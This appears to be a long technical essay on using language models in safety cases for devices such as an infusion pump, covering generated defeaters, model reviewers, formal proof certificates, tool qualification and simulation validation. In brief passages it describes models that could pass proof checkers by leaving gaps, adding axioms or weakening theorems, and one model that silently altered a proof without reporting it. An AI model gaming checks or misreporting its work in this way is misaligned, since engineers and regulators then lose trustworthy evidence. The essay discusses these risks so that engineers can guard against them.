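*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a test in which eight practitioners used a language model while developing safety cases. They added about 32 per cent of the defeaters it generated to their cases. In a separate assessment of 171 generated defeaters, about 5 per cent were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent. Viger argues that an invented defeater is relatively harmless because it creates false doubt rather than the false confidence that invented evidence creates.

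This is a good reason to try models as critics before trusting them as authors, but a long list of weak, easily refuted doubts can make a case look more thoroughly tested than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording a rationale, an underlying assumption and a severity for each one, including those that reviewers dismiss. If the pump's engineers dismiss a power cut because the battery will take over, the card would show that they assumed the battery was charged, and somebody could check how often hospital pumps' batteries are charged.

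### NASA's objection and the replies to it

AI Now cites a NASA review against AI-drafted licensing documents. In that review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, only 8 of which described a study of whether the idea works. They sort these studies into three kinds.

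- Knowledge checks quiz the model about the notation, for example on how many kinds of element a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals online, and knowing the notation is a long way from being able to build a sound argument.
- Replication checks ask whether the model can reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people wrote. The collider test is one of these.
- Comparative studies look for the best model or prompt, usually by measuring the output against the same sort of human-written reference.

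Graydon and Lehman mainly criticize the replication checks. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have repeated an answer it had seen. They were also small academic examples, which leave out much of what the standards for real aircraft require. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not demonstrated efficacy, and that nothing showed an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any domain.

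The review also questions the expected savings. Most of the effort in a safety argument goes into thinking, so automating the typing may save little. Nobody knows how well people supervise a model's output, which is a different task from doing the analysis. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the model with engineers who have a checklist of common defeaters, since a model that has learned the usual patterns may add little beyond the checklist.

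Some of the evidence answers part of the objection. GPT-3.5 did about as well on the drone battery as on the collider, and it is unlikely to have memorised answers for the drone case, which the team had only recently written. But 20 defeaters is a small sample. Wu and colleagues' much larger benchmark addresses both criticisms, because its records come from working engineers' projects and the models had probably not seen them. (The records are now online, so future models may have.) However, each record is a single row of a hazard analysis, and the models rated risk badly. Viger's trial did observe practitioners at work. Their choices show that they found about a third of the defeaters worth keeping, but he reports no comparison with engineers using a checklist.

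So the objection still applies to whole safety arguments. A stronger test would use pumps that makers recalled after a model's training data ended, because of hazards missing from the original analysis. Researchers could give the old design documents to the model and to engineers using a checklist, then compare their answers with what had gone wrong in a hospital instead of with another analyst's list.

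### Models as reviewers and graders

If people cannot keep up with machine-drafted arguments, other models might review them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, including one for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. These models are now old, but the types of mistake they made are instructive. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the claim about preventing overinfusion had no support. Gemini made the same criticism of the claim about underinfusion, which had supporting evidence. It apparently confused the two claims because both were labelled G3. All four models overlooked some unfinished claims. Ordinary software can find every duplicate label and unsupported claim in a structured argument, so it should do that part of the review instead of a language model.

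The four models gave the cases similar average ratings but hardly agreed on individual cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Yu and colleagues had no reference answers, so one of them rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, though a review could score well on all three and still miss the most important flaw.

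Human graders do not always agree either. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to Viger's 171 defeaters, which two experts had marked from 0 to 2 on how specifically each one stated what was wrong, where, and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

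For the "why" marks on a car's cruise control, the two experts agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56 per cent. Both gave most defeaters the top mark, so chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement, and kappa was −0.02. Across both systems and all three questions, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters that the two experts had marked the same way, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. They describe such grading as objective, but "consistent" would be more accurate, because the classifier learned from cases on which the experts agreed and could still make the same mistake every time.

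Agreement was much higher when graders had a reference answer to compare with. In the collider and drone test, the two researchers reached a kappa of 0.81 on whether a generated defeater matched a known one. For the car records, Wu and colleagues used a language model as judge and checked it against certified engineers on 180 outputs, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. These correlations show that the judge can replace the engineers in marking more answers of the same kind, which makes a benchmark of this size practical, but they don't show that a hazard is real or that the reference is complete. If a model proposed a real danger that the engineers had overlooked, the engineers and the judge might well both mark it down.

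Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, tested whether software can tell human-written assurance cases from machine-written ones. Their neural network distinguished human cases from GPT-4o's with an F1 score of about 0.94. The collection held 217 generated cases and 46 human ones, so a program that called every case machine-written would be right 83 per cent of the time. Thirty-nine of the human cases were in a different format from the rest, and GPT-4o had added the links between elements of the generated cases in a separate step. The network may have learned to recognise the format or the added links. Ikhwantri and Marijan say the network does not assess quality.

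Their comparison of content is more useful to a reviewer. In the two sets of generated cases, GPT-4o reproduced 75 and 99 per cent of the elements in the human versions. The links between those elements matched far less well, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.18. The way GPT-4o added the links may explain part of this gap, but the gap still suggests that reviewers should question how a drafted argument gets from one claim to the next, even when all the expected claims are there.

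### Estimating what both lists missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on hazard lists. Suppose the pump's engineers find 40 real hazards and the model, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The model found half of the engineers' hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, then its 30 are half of the total:

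total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are missing from both.

The estimate is valid only if a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is doubtful here, because the engineers and the model have learned from much the same standards, textbooks and recall notices. (Two models can share errors for similar reasons.) Suppose the pump has another 30 hazards that none of those sources mention, such as a reaction between the new tubing and a particular drug. Neither the engineers nor the model will list them. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60, but the pump has 90 hazards and 40 of them are missing from both lists.

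In general, let N be the true number of hazards, and let p and q be the shares of them that the engineers and the model find. If the share that both find is larger than p × q by an amount c, then

estimate = N × pq / (pq + c).

Shared blind spots make c positive, which makes the estimate lower than N. In the example, pq is 0.148 and c is 0.074, so the estimate is two-thirds of the true value of 90.

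The formula can also overestimate the total. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compares how well people and models find usability defects in software. The human inspectors found 56.7 per cent of the known defects and Google's Gemini found 43.3 per cent. Together they found 84.3 per cent, so the overlap was 15.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent expected from independent searches. The formula would have put the total 56 per cent above the number of known defects. Some of that excess could be real, because there may be defects that nobody found.

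The figures from Viger's practitioners are closer to safety work. About 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30 per cent only from the model. If these are shares of everything found, 47 per cent came from both, and the formula implies 23 × 30 / 47, or about 15, undiscovered defeaters for every 100 found. This estimate holds only if the people finished their lists before they saw the model's suggestions, so a pump maker who wants to use this method should have its engineers do the same.

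Engineers must also decide when two entries describe the same hazard. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared entries by identifier, so it reported total disagreement between analyses that merely used different names for the same controllers. If the pump's engineers recognised only 12 of the 20 shared hazards, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 100.

A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, once the engineers have ruled out poor matching, but a low estimate is not enough for the maker to claim that the list is complete. The maker can test that claim better by comparing the lists with the complaints and recalls for similar pumps that the FDA tells makers to search, provided that nobody used those records to write the lists. Suppose the records contain 15 distinct hazards and 6 are on neither list. The engineers and the model together found 9 of the 15, or 60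 per cent, whereas the capture-recapture estimate implied that they had found 50 of 60, or 83 per cent.

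## Proofs and certificates that a simple program can check

A formal proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, unlike a hazard list, which doesn't show whether it is complete. A certificate is an object, such as a proof, that a simple program can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in under a minute. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

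A certificate lets a safety case rely on the checker instead of the AI system. The AI system can be huge, opaque and often wrong, as long as the checker rejects its mistakes and is small enough for people to examine. Repeated attempts also do not weaken the evidence. A proof that a sound checker accepts on the thirtieth attempt is as good as one it accepts on the first, whereas if thirty alarm designs were tried on a noisy test bench, one might pass by luck.

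### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The tools around the kernel search for steps automatically. Bugs in these tools don't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

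The best-known verified system is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that an Isabelle proof shows that all of seL4's C code behaves as its formal specification requires, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. Anyone relying on such a proof still has to trust the proof checker's kernel, the axioms, the formal model of C and the processor that runs the code. They also have to trust that the specification describes the right behaviour.

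AI systems add the risk that a model will satisfy the checker without proving the theorem. Lean and Coq both let users leave gaps in a proof to fill later and add new axioms. A model could use either feature to "prove" anything, or it could quietly weaken the theorem. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) use checks that block gaps and new axioms and reject any attempt in which the model has dropped or altered a theorem it was supposed to prove.

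### A stability certificate by hand

Certificates can also cover physical behaviour. Let x be a device's distance from its set point, in suitable units, and let it change over time according to

dx/dt = −x + x³.

Close to the set point the −x term dominates and pulls the device back, while further out the x³ term drives it away. Simulations could test many starting points but never all of them. A method due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov avoids simulation. It needs a function V, rather like an energy, that is zero at the set point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the device moves. A machine proposes V = x². By the chain rule,

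dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

The rate of change of V = x² is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. A device that starts at x = 0.9 has V = 0.81, and since V can only fall, x can never reach 1 and must settle towards 0. The same three lines of algebra cover every starting point between −1 and 1, and checking them doesn't require knowing how the machine found x².

If the machine had claimed that V works for |x| < 1.2, the point x = 1.1 would refute it, because dV/dt is about +0.51 there. In general, such a counterexample shows that the proposed V fails, but another V might still work. In this case no other V would work either, because dx/dt is also positive at x = 1.1 and the device runs away.

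### How machines find certificates for larger systems

There is no general method for finding V in a system with many interacting variables, so researchers train neural networks to represent it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop. A learner samples states of the system and trains the network, penalising it wherever a sampled state breaks one of Lyapunov's conditions. A solver then searches the whole region, not just the sampled states, for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and trains the network again. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate for that region.

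*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this loop to vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids. Training starts from 30,000 pairs of states. The method then adds each counterexample it finds, along with 20 slightly altered copies, so that the network also corrects its behaviour near the counterexample.

A barrier certificate is a related function B that proves safety instead of stability. It is positive or zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. On the boundary where B = 0, the system always moves towards the positive side, so it can never reach an unsafe state.

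Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, have a language model write such functions as formulas. One of their systems has two variables, starts within 0.6 of the origin, and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a control rule together with

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

whose boundary is a circle of radius 1 around the origin. That left four conditions to prove: that the control rule stays within its limits, that B has the right sign at the start, that it has the right sign in the unsafe disc, and that it rises everywhere on the circle. Solvers confirmed the first three. The last contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time after 30 seconds. The model then wrote a Lean proof. Two attempts failed on technical errors, and the third established that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 all round the circle.

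The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77 per cent), compared with 60 per cent when the model had one try and no feedback. Solvers alone could not settle 22 of those 81. For the other 24 problems, the search found no certificate that passed, which does not show that those systems are unsafe.

Some solvers, such as dReal, work to a tolerance. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that dReal confirmed a neural controller for a chaotic system with the tolerance set at 0.0001. When dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the result holds for the exact problem. When it reports a possible counterexample, it may have solved only a slightly loosened version. With V = x², for instance, dV/dt at x = 0.005 is −0.00005, which is close enough to zero for dReal to report a violation that isn't there. Engineers often avoid this by excluding a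 small neighbourhood of the set point from the check, so the certificate does not cover it. Cao and colleagues keep the exact condition and send it to Lean.

### Success rates on software and controllers

Control software makes discrete decisions, while the physical system it controls changes continuously. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for such combined systems. Their five test problems included a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction that must not overheat and the coolant system of a nuclear plant. KeYmaera X could prove none of them automatically on its own, but with GPT-5 it proved all five, under a limit of eight runs and $24 of model use. The coolant proof had taken a human expert three days. When GPT-5 also had to work out the safe control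 rules, it succeeded on four of the five. Five problems chosen by the researchers are too few to establish a general success rate, but they are much more like the problems in a safety case than mathematics competition problems are.

Results on software come from larger samples. Kan and colleagues removed the human-written proofs from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They did the same for Iris-based proofs about the standard libraries of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove each lemma, or intermediate theorem, again. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) took the tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports results on seL4 from a model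 small enough to run on a company's own computers.

| Work and model | Material | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Iris core, 4,257 lemmas | 100% |
| Kan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Rust libraries, 217 lemmas | 100% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight Rust systems, 849 tasks | 94% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 460 of those tasks, without the human experts' helper lemmas | 87% |
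| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Hardest project, without helper lemmas | 41% |
| *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, AutoReal-Prover | seL4 | 52% |

Opus 4.7 proved 79 per cent of the Iris lemmas at the first attempt. One lemma needed 28 of the 30 retries allowed, and the whole run took about 380 hours of model time. People had already written the theorems for every row of the table. The success rate fell to 41 per cent, at an average of $96 a task, when the model also had to break a long proof into smaller ones. A pump maker with new software and no lemmas should expect results closer to those of this harder test.

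Some of these proofs were public before the models were trained, so a model may have remembered a few. A remembered proof is still valid if the kernel accepts it. Memory matters only for predicting how well a model will do on unpublished code, and the evidence on that is encouraging. Opus 4.5 proved 93 per cent of the tasks from an unreleased operating system, and Opus 4.7 proved all 72 lemmas in a part of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

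The trusted part differs between these studies. Yang and colleagues' tasks run on Verus, which relies on a solver instead of a small kernel, and Cao and colleagues accept a solver's result wherever they can get one. A solver is a large program, so a safety case that uses its result depends on trusting far more code than one that uses a proof checked by a kernel.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others.

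Every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had a Lean certificate. In its later release of 700 manuscripts, only about 42 per cent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries about serious errors among the unformalised proofs. The model took about three hours of computing per result on average, and human referees cannot work nearly that fast.

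For a safety case, the unformalised results remain machine-proposed until a mathematician checks them or somebody formalises them.

### What a correct proof can still miss

*Metrics for Large Language Model-Generated Proofs in a High-Assurance Application Domain*, Tahat's talk on GPT-4 and Coq, calls a theorem prover a foolproof "hallucination detector". This is nearly right for the proof itself, but not for the theorem, the physical model behind it or the choice of what to prove.

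A valid proof does not cover a hazard that the specification omits. For example, a proof may show that an infusion pump's alarm sounds within two seconds of the pressure reaching a threshold. But when the needle slips out of the vein, the pressure usually stays below the threshold, so the alarm does not sound. The checker cannot flag this because nobody gave it a theorem about slipped needles. If engineers derive their theorems from a hazard list, any hazard missing from the list will also be missing from the theorems.

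The model of the plant, meaning the physical system under control, may also differ from the real one. If the device in the stability example actually follows

dx/dt = −x + 2x³,

then dV/dt is −2x²(1 − 2x²) and the safe range shrinks to |x| < 0.71. A device that starts at 0.8 runs away, although the certificate for the original equation covers 0.8. The pump could fail in the same way. A proof that assumes the tubing takes up at most 0.45 ml guarantees an alarm within 54 seconds at 30 ml/h. The softer tubing that delayed the alarm to 71 seconds takes up about 0.59 ml, so the proof no longer applies. Only measurements can reveal such a mismatch. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) therefore pairs a KeYmaera X proof about a self-driving controller with a monitor that runs during operation.

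Rounding errors can make a checker accept a false condition. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 instead of 1. A checker testing whether this quantity is at most zero would wrongly accept it. The checker can avoid this error by using exact fractions, or intervals that it always rounds outwards. The pump's processor also rounds when it runs the controller, and a theorem about exact real numbers does not cover that rounding unless the model includes it.

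The hardest failure to notice is a formal statement that differs from what the engineer meant. An engineer who wants the alarm to continue until a nurse responds might write, "Whenever the alarm goes from on to off, a nurse has pressed the acknowledge key." Software that never turns the alarm on satisfies this statement. Yang and colleagues note that a verifier can check code against a specification but cannot check that the specification matches the user's intent. Running the checker on deliberately faulty software can expose this mismatch. If a pump whose alarm never sounds passes, the engineer needs a second theorem stating that the alarm comes on when it should.

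OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of its announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two proofs do not correspond. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the Lean proof needs five and so proves a weaker result. In a smaller test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is +1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof of the same theorem.

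Neither case makes the formal theorem false. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters when an engineer uses a result from the written version. If a report on the pump derives an intermediate bound of 40 seconds but the Lean proof establishes only 55, the safety case can claim only 55.

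Even the headline result needs careful reading. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that OpenAI's construction adds a specially designed external force to the fluid, and regards the case without one as the real question. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But a safety case usually depends on a few theorems, which people can read line by line. They should agree on the wording of these theorems before the AI system starts looking for a proof, and the system should not be able to change it afterwards.

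### When a tool needs qualification

Industry standards already have rules for software tools whose mistakes could end up in a safety-critical product. Tool qualification means gathering evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its job in development.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires a tool to be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, defines five levels of qualification, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For the most critical software, a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's code needs TQL-1, because it could insert an error. A tool that can only fail to detect an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers also use its result to justify dropping another check or development step.

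For cars, ISO 26262 requires the maker to assess whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If it could, the maker must also assess how confident it can be that something else would prevent or catch that error. If confidence is high, the tool is rated TCL1, the lowest tool confidence level, and needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the maker must qualify the tool, for example by validating it or assessing how its developers built it.

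IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the running code. T2 tools test or verify, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of the running code or otherwise contributes to it. A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the system's maker must have effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults might cause in the finished system.

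| Standard | AI system that writes control code | Program that checks proofs about the code |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | No qualification if engineers verify the code in full as prescribed; otherwise up to TQL-1 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 for critical software if its verdict also replaces other activities |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1, with no qualification, if later checks are very likely to catch its errors | Depends on what would catch the checker's own errors |
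| IEC 61508 | T3: evidence of conformance, or measures to control resulting failures | T2: an assessment of how much the maker relies on it and how it could fail |

Qualifying a language model as a code generator at TQL-1 seems infeasible. The maker would have to write precise requirements for what the tool does with every permitted input, then review and test its internals against them. Nobody knows how to write such requirements for billions of trained weights, and a vendor may replace the model before the aircraft is finished. By comparison, a proof checker has a short requirement, which is to accept only valid proofs.

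The maker of a medical pump can qualify the checker instead of the AI system and make no safety claim that depends on the AI system's reliability. This works only for errors that the checker would catch. If an AI system writes the pump's alarm code and a proof that only a nurse can silence the alarm, the proof does not show that the code runs fast enough or that the compiler translated it correctly. Engineers still have to verify those properties by the usual means. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, sets out when a proof can replace other verification. Pump makers follow medical standards instead, but they can divide the work between the AI system and the checker in the same way.

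How much engineers must check also depends on what the AI system wrote. If it wrote only the proof, its mistakes cause delays, because the checker rejects a bad proof. If it also wrote the theorem, an engineer has to review the theorem as carefully as any other safety requirement. If it wrote the hazard list, a proof checker cannot check that list. A car maker could hardly claim high confidence that a reviewer would notice a missing hazard, so under ISO 26262 an AI system that drafts the only hazard list would not be classified as TCL1. Engineers who want to use such a system without qualifying it have to do their own hazard analysis and use the system's list as a supplement.

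## Testing predictions against physical measurements

Engineers have to check predictions of physical behaviour against measurements, as they do with the physical assumptions behind a proof. The predictions come from simulations, which solve equations for the device, or from learned surrogate models. Engineers measure the device under a few conditions and compare the results with the predictions. They then have to argue that the model is also accurate enough under the conditions they did not measure.

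The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has two verification and validation (V&V) standards for this work. V&V 20 sets out how to compare a simulated value with a measured one. V&V 40, published in 2018 for medical devices, helps makers decide how much evidence a model needs, given what depends on it. The FDA based its guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), on V&V 40. A 2024 FDA webinar of the same title explains the guidance and divides the process into nine steps, from stating a question to reporting on the model's credibility.

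For a simulation, the specification is a set of equations, so verification means checking that the software solves them correctly and estimating the numerical error. Validation means checking whether the equations describe the real device, which, unlike verification, requires physical measurements.

### The question, the context of use and the risk

The process starts with a question about the device rather than the model. The question should be narrow, and "Is the pump safe?" is too broad. FDA's example in the webinar is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading it is likely to meet. For the infusion pump, the question might be whether, with the new softer tubing, a blocked line triggers an alarm within 60 seconds at every flow rate of 30 ml/h and above.

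The context of use then describes what the model predicts, where its inputs come from and what other evidence will help answer the question. Suppose the pump's model predicts the alarm delay for 500 combinations of flow, temperature and tubing batch, and technicians test only a few of them by clamping the line. The context of use has to include this, because the answer will depend mostly on the model.

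Model risk is the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision that harms someone. It combines two ratings:

- Influence is the weight of the model's results relative to the other evidence. It is high if the model is the only evidence and lower if bench, animal or clinical tests address the same question.
- Consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer, taking into account both how severe the harm would be and how likely. The maker rates it without considering the model at all.

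For a drug that wears off in two minutes, the consequence of a late alarm is high no matter how the maker predicted the delay. Extra bench tests can lower the model's influence, but they don't reduce the consequence.

The risk rating determines how rigorous the validation should be. V&V 40 divides validation into factors and suggests levels of rigour for each. For the number of test samples, the levels are a single sample, several samples, and enough for statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify the middle level. FDA recommends that the maker explain beforehand why the planned evidence would be enough, and discuss that plan with the agency. Once the results are in, the maker argues again that the evidence is enough.

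No formula turns all this into a score. Brent Craven, one of the FDA scientists at the webinar, said that the final judgement often comes down to a justification and is sometimes subjective. That is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both hip implants and heart valves, but it means two reviewers could disagree about the same model. A limit that the maker wrote down before the test gives them a firmer basis for discussion.

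### Which measurements count

The 2023 guidance sorts the evidence for a model into eight categories. Some are forms of validation, which compare the model's predictions with independent data from bench tests, animals or patients, or whole populations. Calibration, in which engineers adjust the model until it fits known data, is weaker evidence. If the pump's engineers measure a delay of 46 seconds and then change the tubing's stiffness in the model until it predicts 46, the agreement shows only that they adjusted the model correctly, so they need another measurement to test it.

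A model may also reproduce a known effect that nobody built into it, which the guidance calls emergent behaviour. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the guidance treats this as relatively weak evidence. A model of the pump in which the alarm comes later at lower flows reproduces a real effect, but almost any pump model would do the same, including one whose alarm times were wrong by half a minute.

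A less lifelike measurement is sometimes the better reference. A metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan, and engineers use models to predict how much. Clinical data would make a poor test of such a model because heating inside a patient is very difficult to measure, so engineers measure it in a bench apparatus instead. They then have to argue that the apparatus resembles a patient closely enough, just as the pump's maker has to argue that a clamp resembles a kinked line.

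The maker should also choose the acceptance limit before the comparison. The international guidance *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (FDA, 2026) recommends writing the analysis plan, including the criteria for judging the model, before looking at the data or running the analysis, as appropriate. For the pump, the limit comes from the claim. If the model predicts 52 seconds at 30 ml/h and the claim allows 60, the model may underestimate the delay by at most 8 seconds.

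### Comparing one prediction with one measurement

Suppose technicians clamp the line at 39 ml/h. (All the pump figures here are invented.) The simulation predicts a delay S of 40 seconds, and the measured delay D is 46 seconds. V&V 20 calls the difference the comparison error:

E = S − D = 40 − 46 = −6 s.

This is not yet the error of the model itself. The simulation also contains numerical error and error from its inputs, and the measurement has an error of its own. If T is the true delay, then

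S = T + model error + numerical error + input error,

D = T + measurement error.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E = model error + (numerical error + input error − measurement error).

Nobody knows the errors in the brackets, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the errors are independent, their standard uncertainties combine as

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

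Engineers estimate u_num by repeating the simulation with smaller steps in time and space and seeing how much the answer moves. Here it is 1 second. For u_input, they vary the inputs within their known uncertainty. If the volume that the tubing takes up is uncertain by 5 per cent, so is the delay, which makes 2 seconds. The timer, the clamp and the limited number of sample pumps contribute another 2 seconds as u_D. Then

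u_val = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 s.

At two standard uncertainties, the model error is −6 ± 6 seconds, or between −12 and 0. At this flow, the model may be exactly right, or it may predict the alarm up to 12 seconds too early. The limit was 8 seconds, so the test has not shown that the model is good enough. Without a limit, an engineer might have accepted the 6-second difference as a pass.

A crude experiment can also make a bad model look acceptable. If poor timing had made u_val 10 seconds, the 6-second difference would have been well within the noise, and someone might have reported that prediction and measurement agreed. But the model error could then have been anywhere between −26 and +14 seconds. Agreement within the uncertainty is useful only if the uncertainty is small compared with the error the safety case can tolerate.

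Numerical error can be far larger than in the pump example. In 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian oil platform, sank in a fjord during a ballasting test. Investigators traced the failure to a computer model that had divided part of the structure too coarsely and underestimated the shear stresses by about 47 per cent, so some walls were too thin. A more careful calculation after the accident put the failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65. The match supports the equations, although the analysts already knew the actual depth. Refining the model before construction would have exposed the error without any measurement.

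### From the tested flow to the claim

The safety case depends on the delay at 30 ml/h, the lowest flow it covers, where the simulation predicts 52 seconds. The true delay is the prediction minus the model error. If the error is the same as at 39 ml/h, the true delay lies between 52 and 52 + 12 = 64 seconds. The best estimate, 58 seconds, would satisfy the 60-second claim. However, the maker cannot support that claim because the evidence does not rule out a delay of 64 seconds.

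Carrying the error over to the new flow is itself an assumption. A constant error in seconds would make sense if the model had left out a fixed delay, such as the time the software takes to confirm a pressure reading. Suppose the model has instead underestimated how much fluid the softer tubing takes up. The delay is the volume divided by the flow, so the error grows as the flow falls. A delay that could be 52 seconds at 39 ml/h could then be

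52 × 39 / 30 = 67.6 s

at 30 ml/h. The comparison at 39 ml/h cannot show which explanation is right.

The range also excludes the numerical and input errors in the new prediction. If these errors are as large as the earlier ones and independent of them, the constant-error range widens to about 50.5 to 65.5 seconds. All these figures describe the average pump, so a safety case that covers every pump must also allow for the slower ones.

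The obvious remedy is to clamp the line at 30 ml/h. In general, engineers should measure at the edge of the conditions that the claim covers, particularly where they expect, based on the physics, that the device will do worst. M15 also distinguishes validation, which compares the model with data and existing knowledge, from applicability, meaning whether the data and model are adequate for the intended use. A well-validated model can still be a poor fit for that use.

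Even then, the technicians cannot clamp the line under all 500 combinations. They need either a reason to expect the model's errors to behave similarly at conditions between the ones they tested, or a statistical method that uses a few measurements to correct many predictions. For flow, the formula for the delay gives them a reason. For a new plastic at low temperature there may be none, so an extra measurement would be useful there.

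### What a learned surrogate adds

A simulation of the pump might take an hour for each combination, while a neural network trained on its results takes a fraction of a second. The network's error has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulation) + (simulation − reality).

The surrogate's error relative to the simulation is easy to check, because engineers can run the simulation as often as computing time allows. Checking the simulation's error relative to the real pump requires bench measurements. Comparing the surrogate directly with the bench can hide both errors, since they may cancel. Suppose that at 39 ml/h the surrogate gives 45 seconds, the simulation 40 and the bench 46. The surrogate seems to be only 1 second off. At 30 ml/h the surrogate might give 47 seconds, the simulation 52 and the bench 58. The errors now add up to 11 seconds, which engineers could not have predicted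 from the direct comparison at 39 ml/h.

Even the first check can mislead if information leaks from the training data into the test data. Suppose the maker simulates 20 tubing designs at 500 settings each and randomly reserves 1,000 of the 10,000 runs for testing. Almost every test run then has close neighbours in the training data, with the same tubing and nearly the same flow. The surrogate can score well by interpolating between them, so a good score is weak evidence that it will be accurate on a new design. Training on 16 designs and testing on the other 4 would be a fairer test. Choosing the best of fifty surrogates by their test scores also makes the winner's score a less reliable measure of its accuracy, because that score will be partly due to luck.

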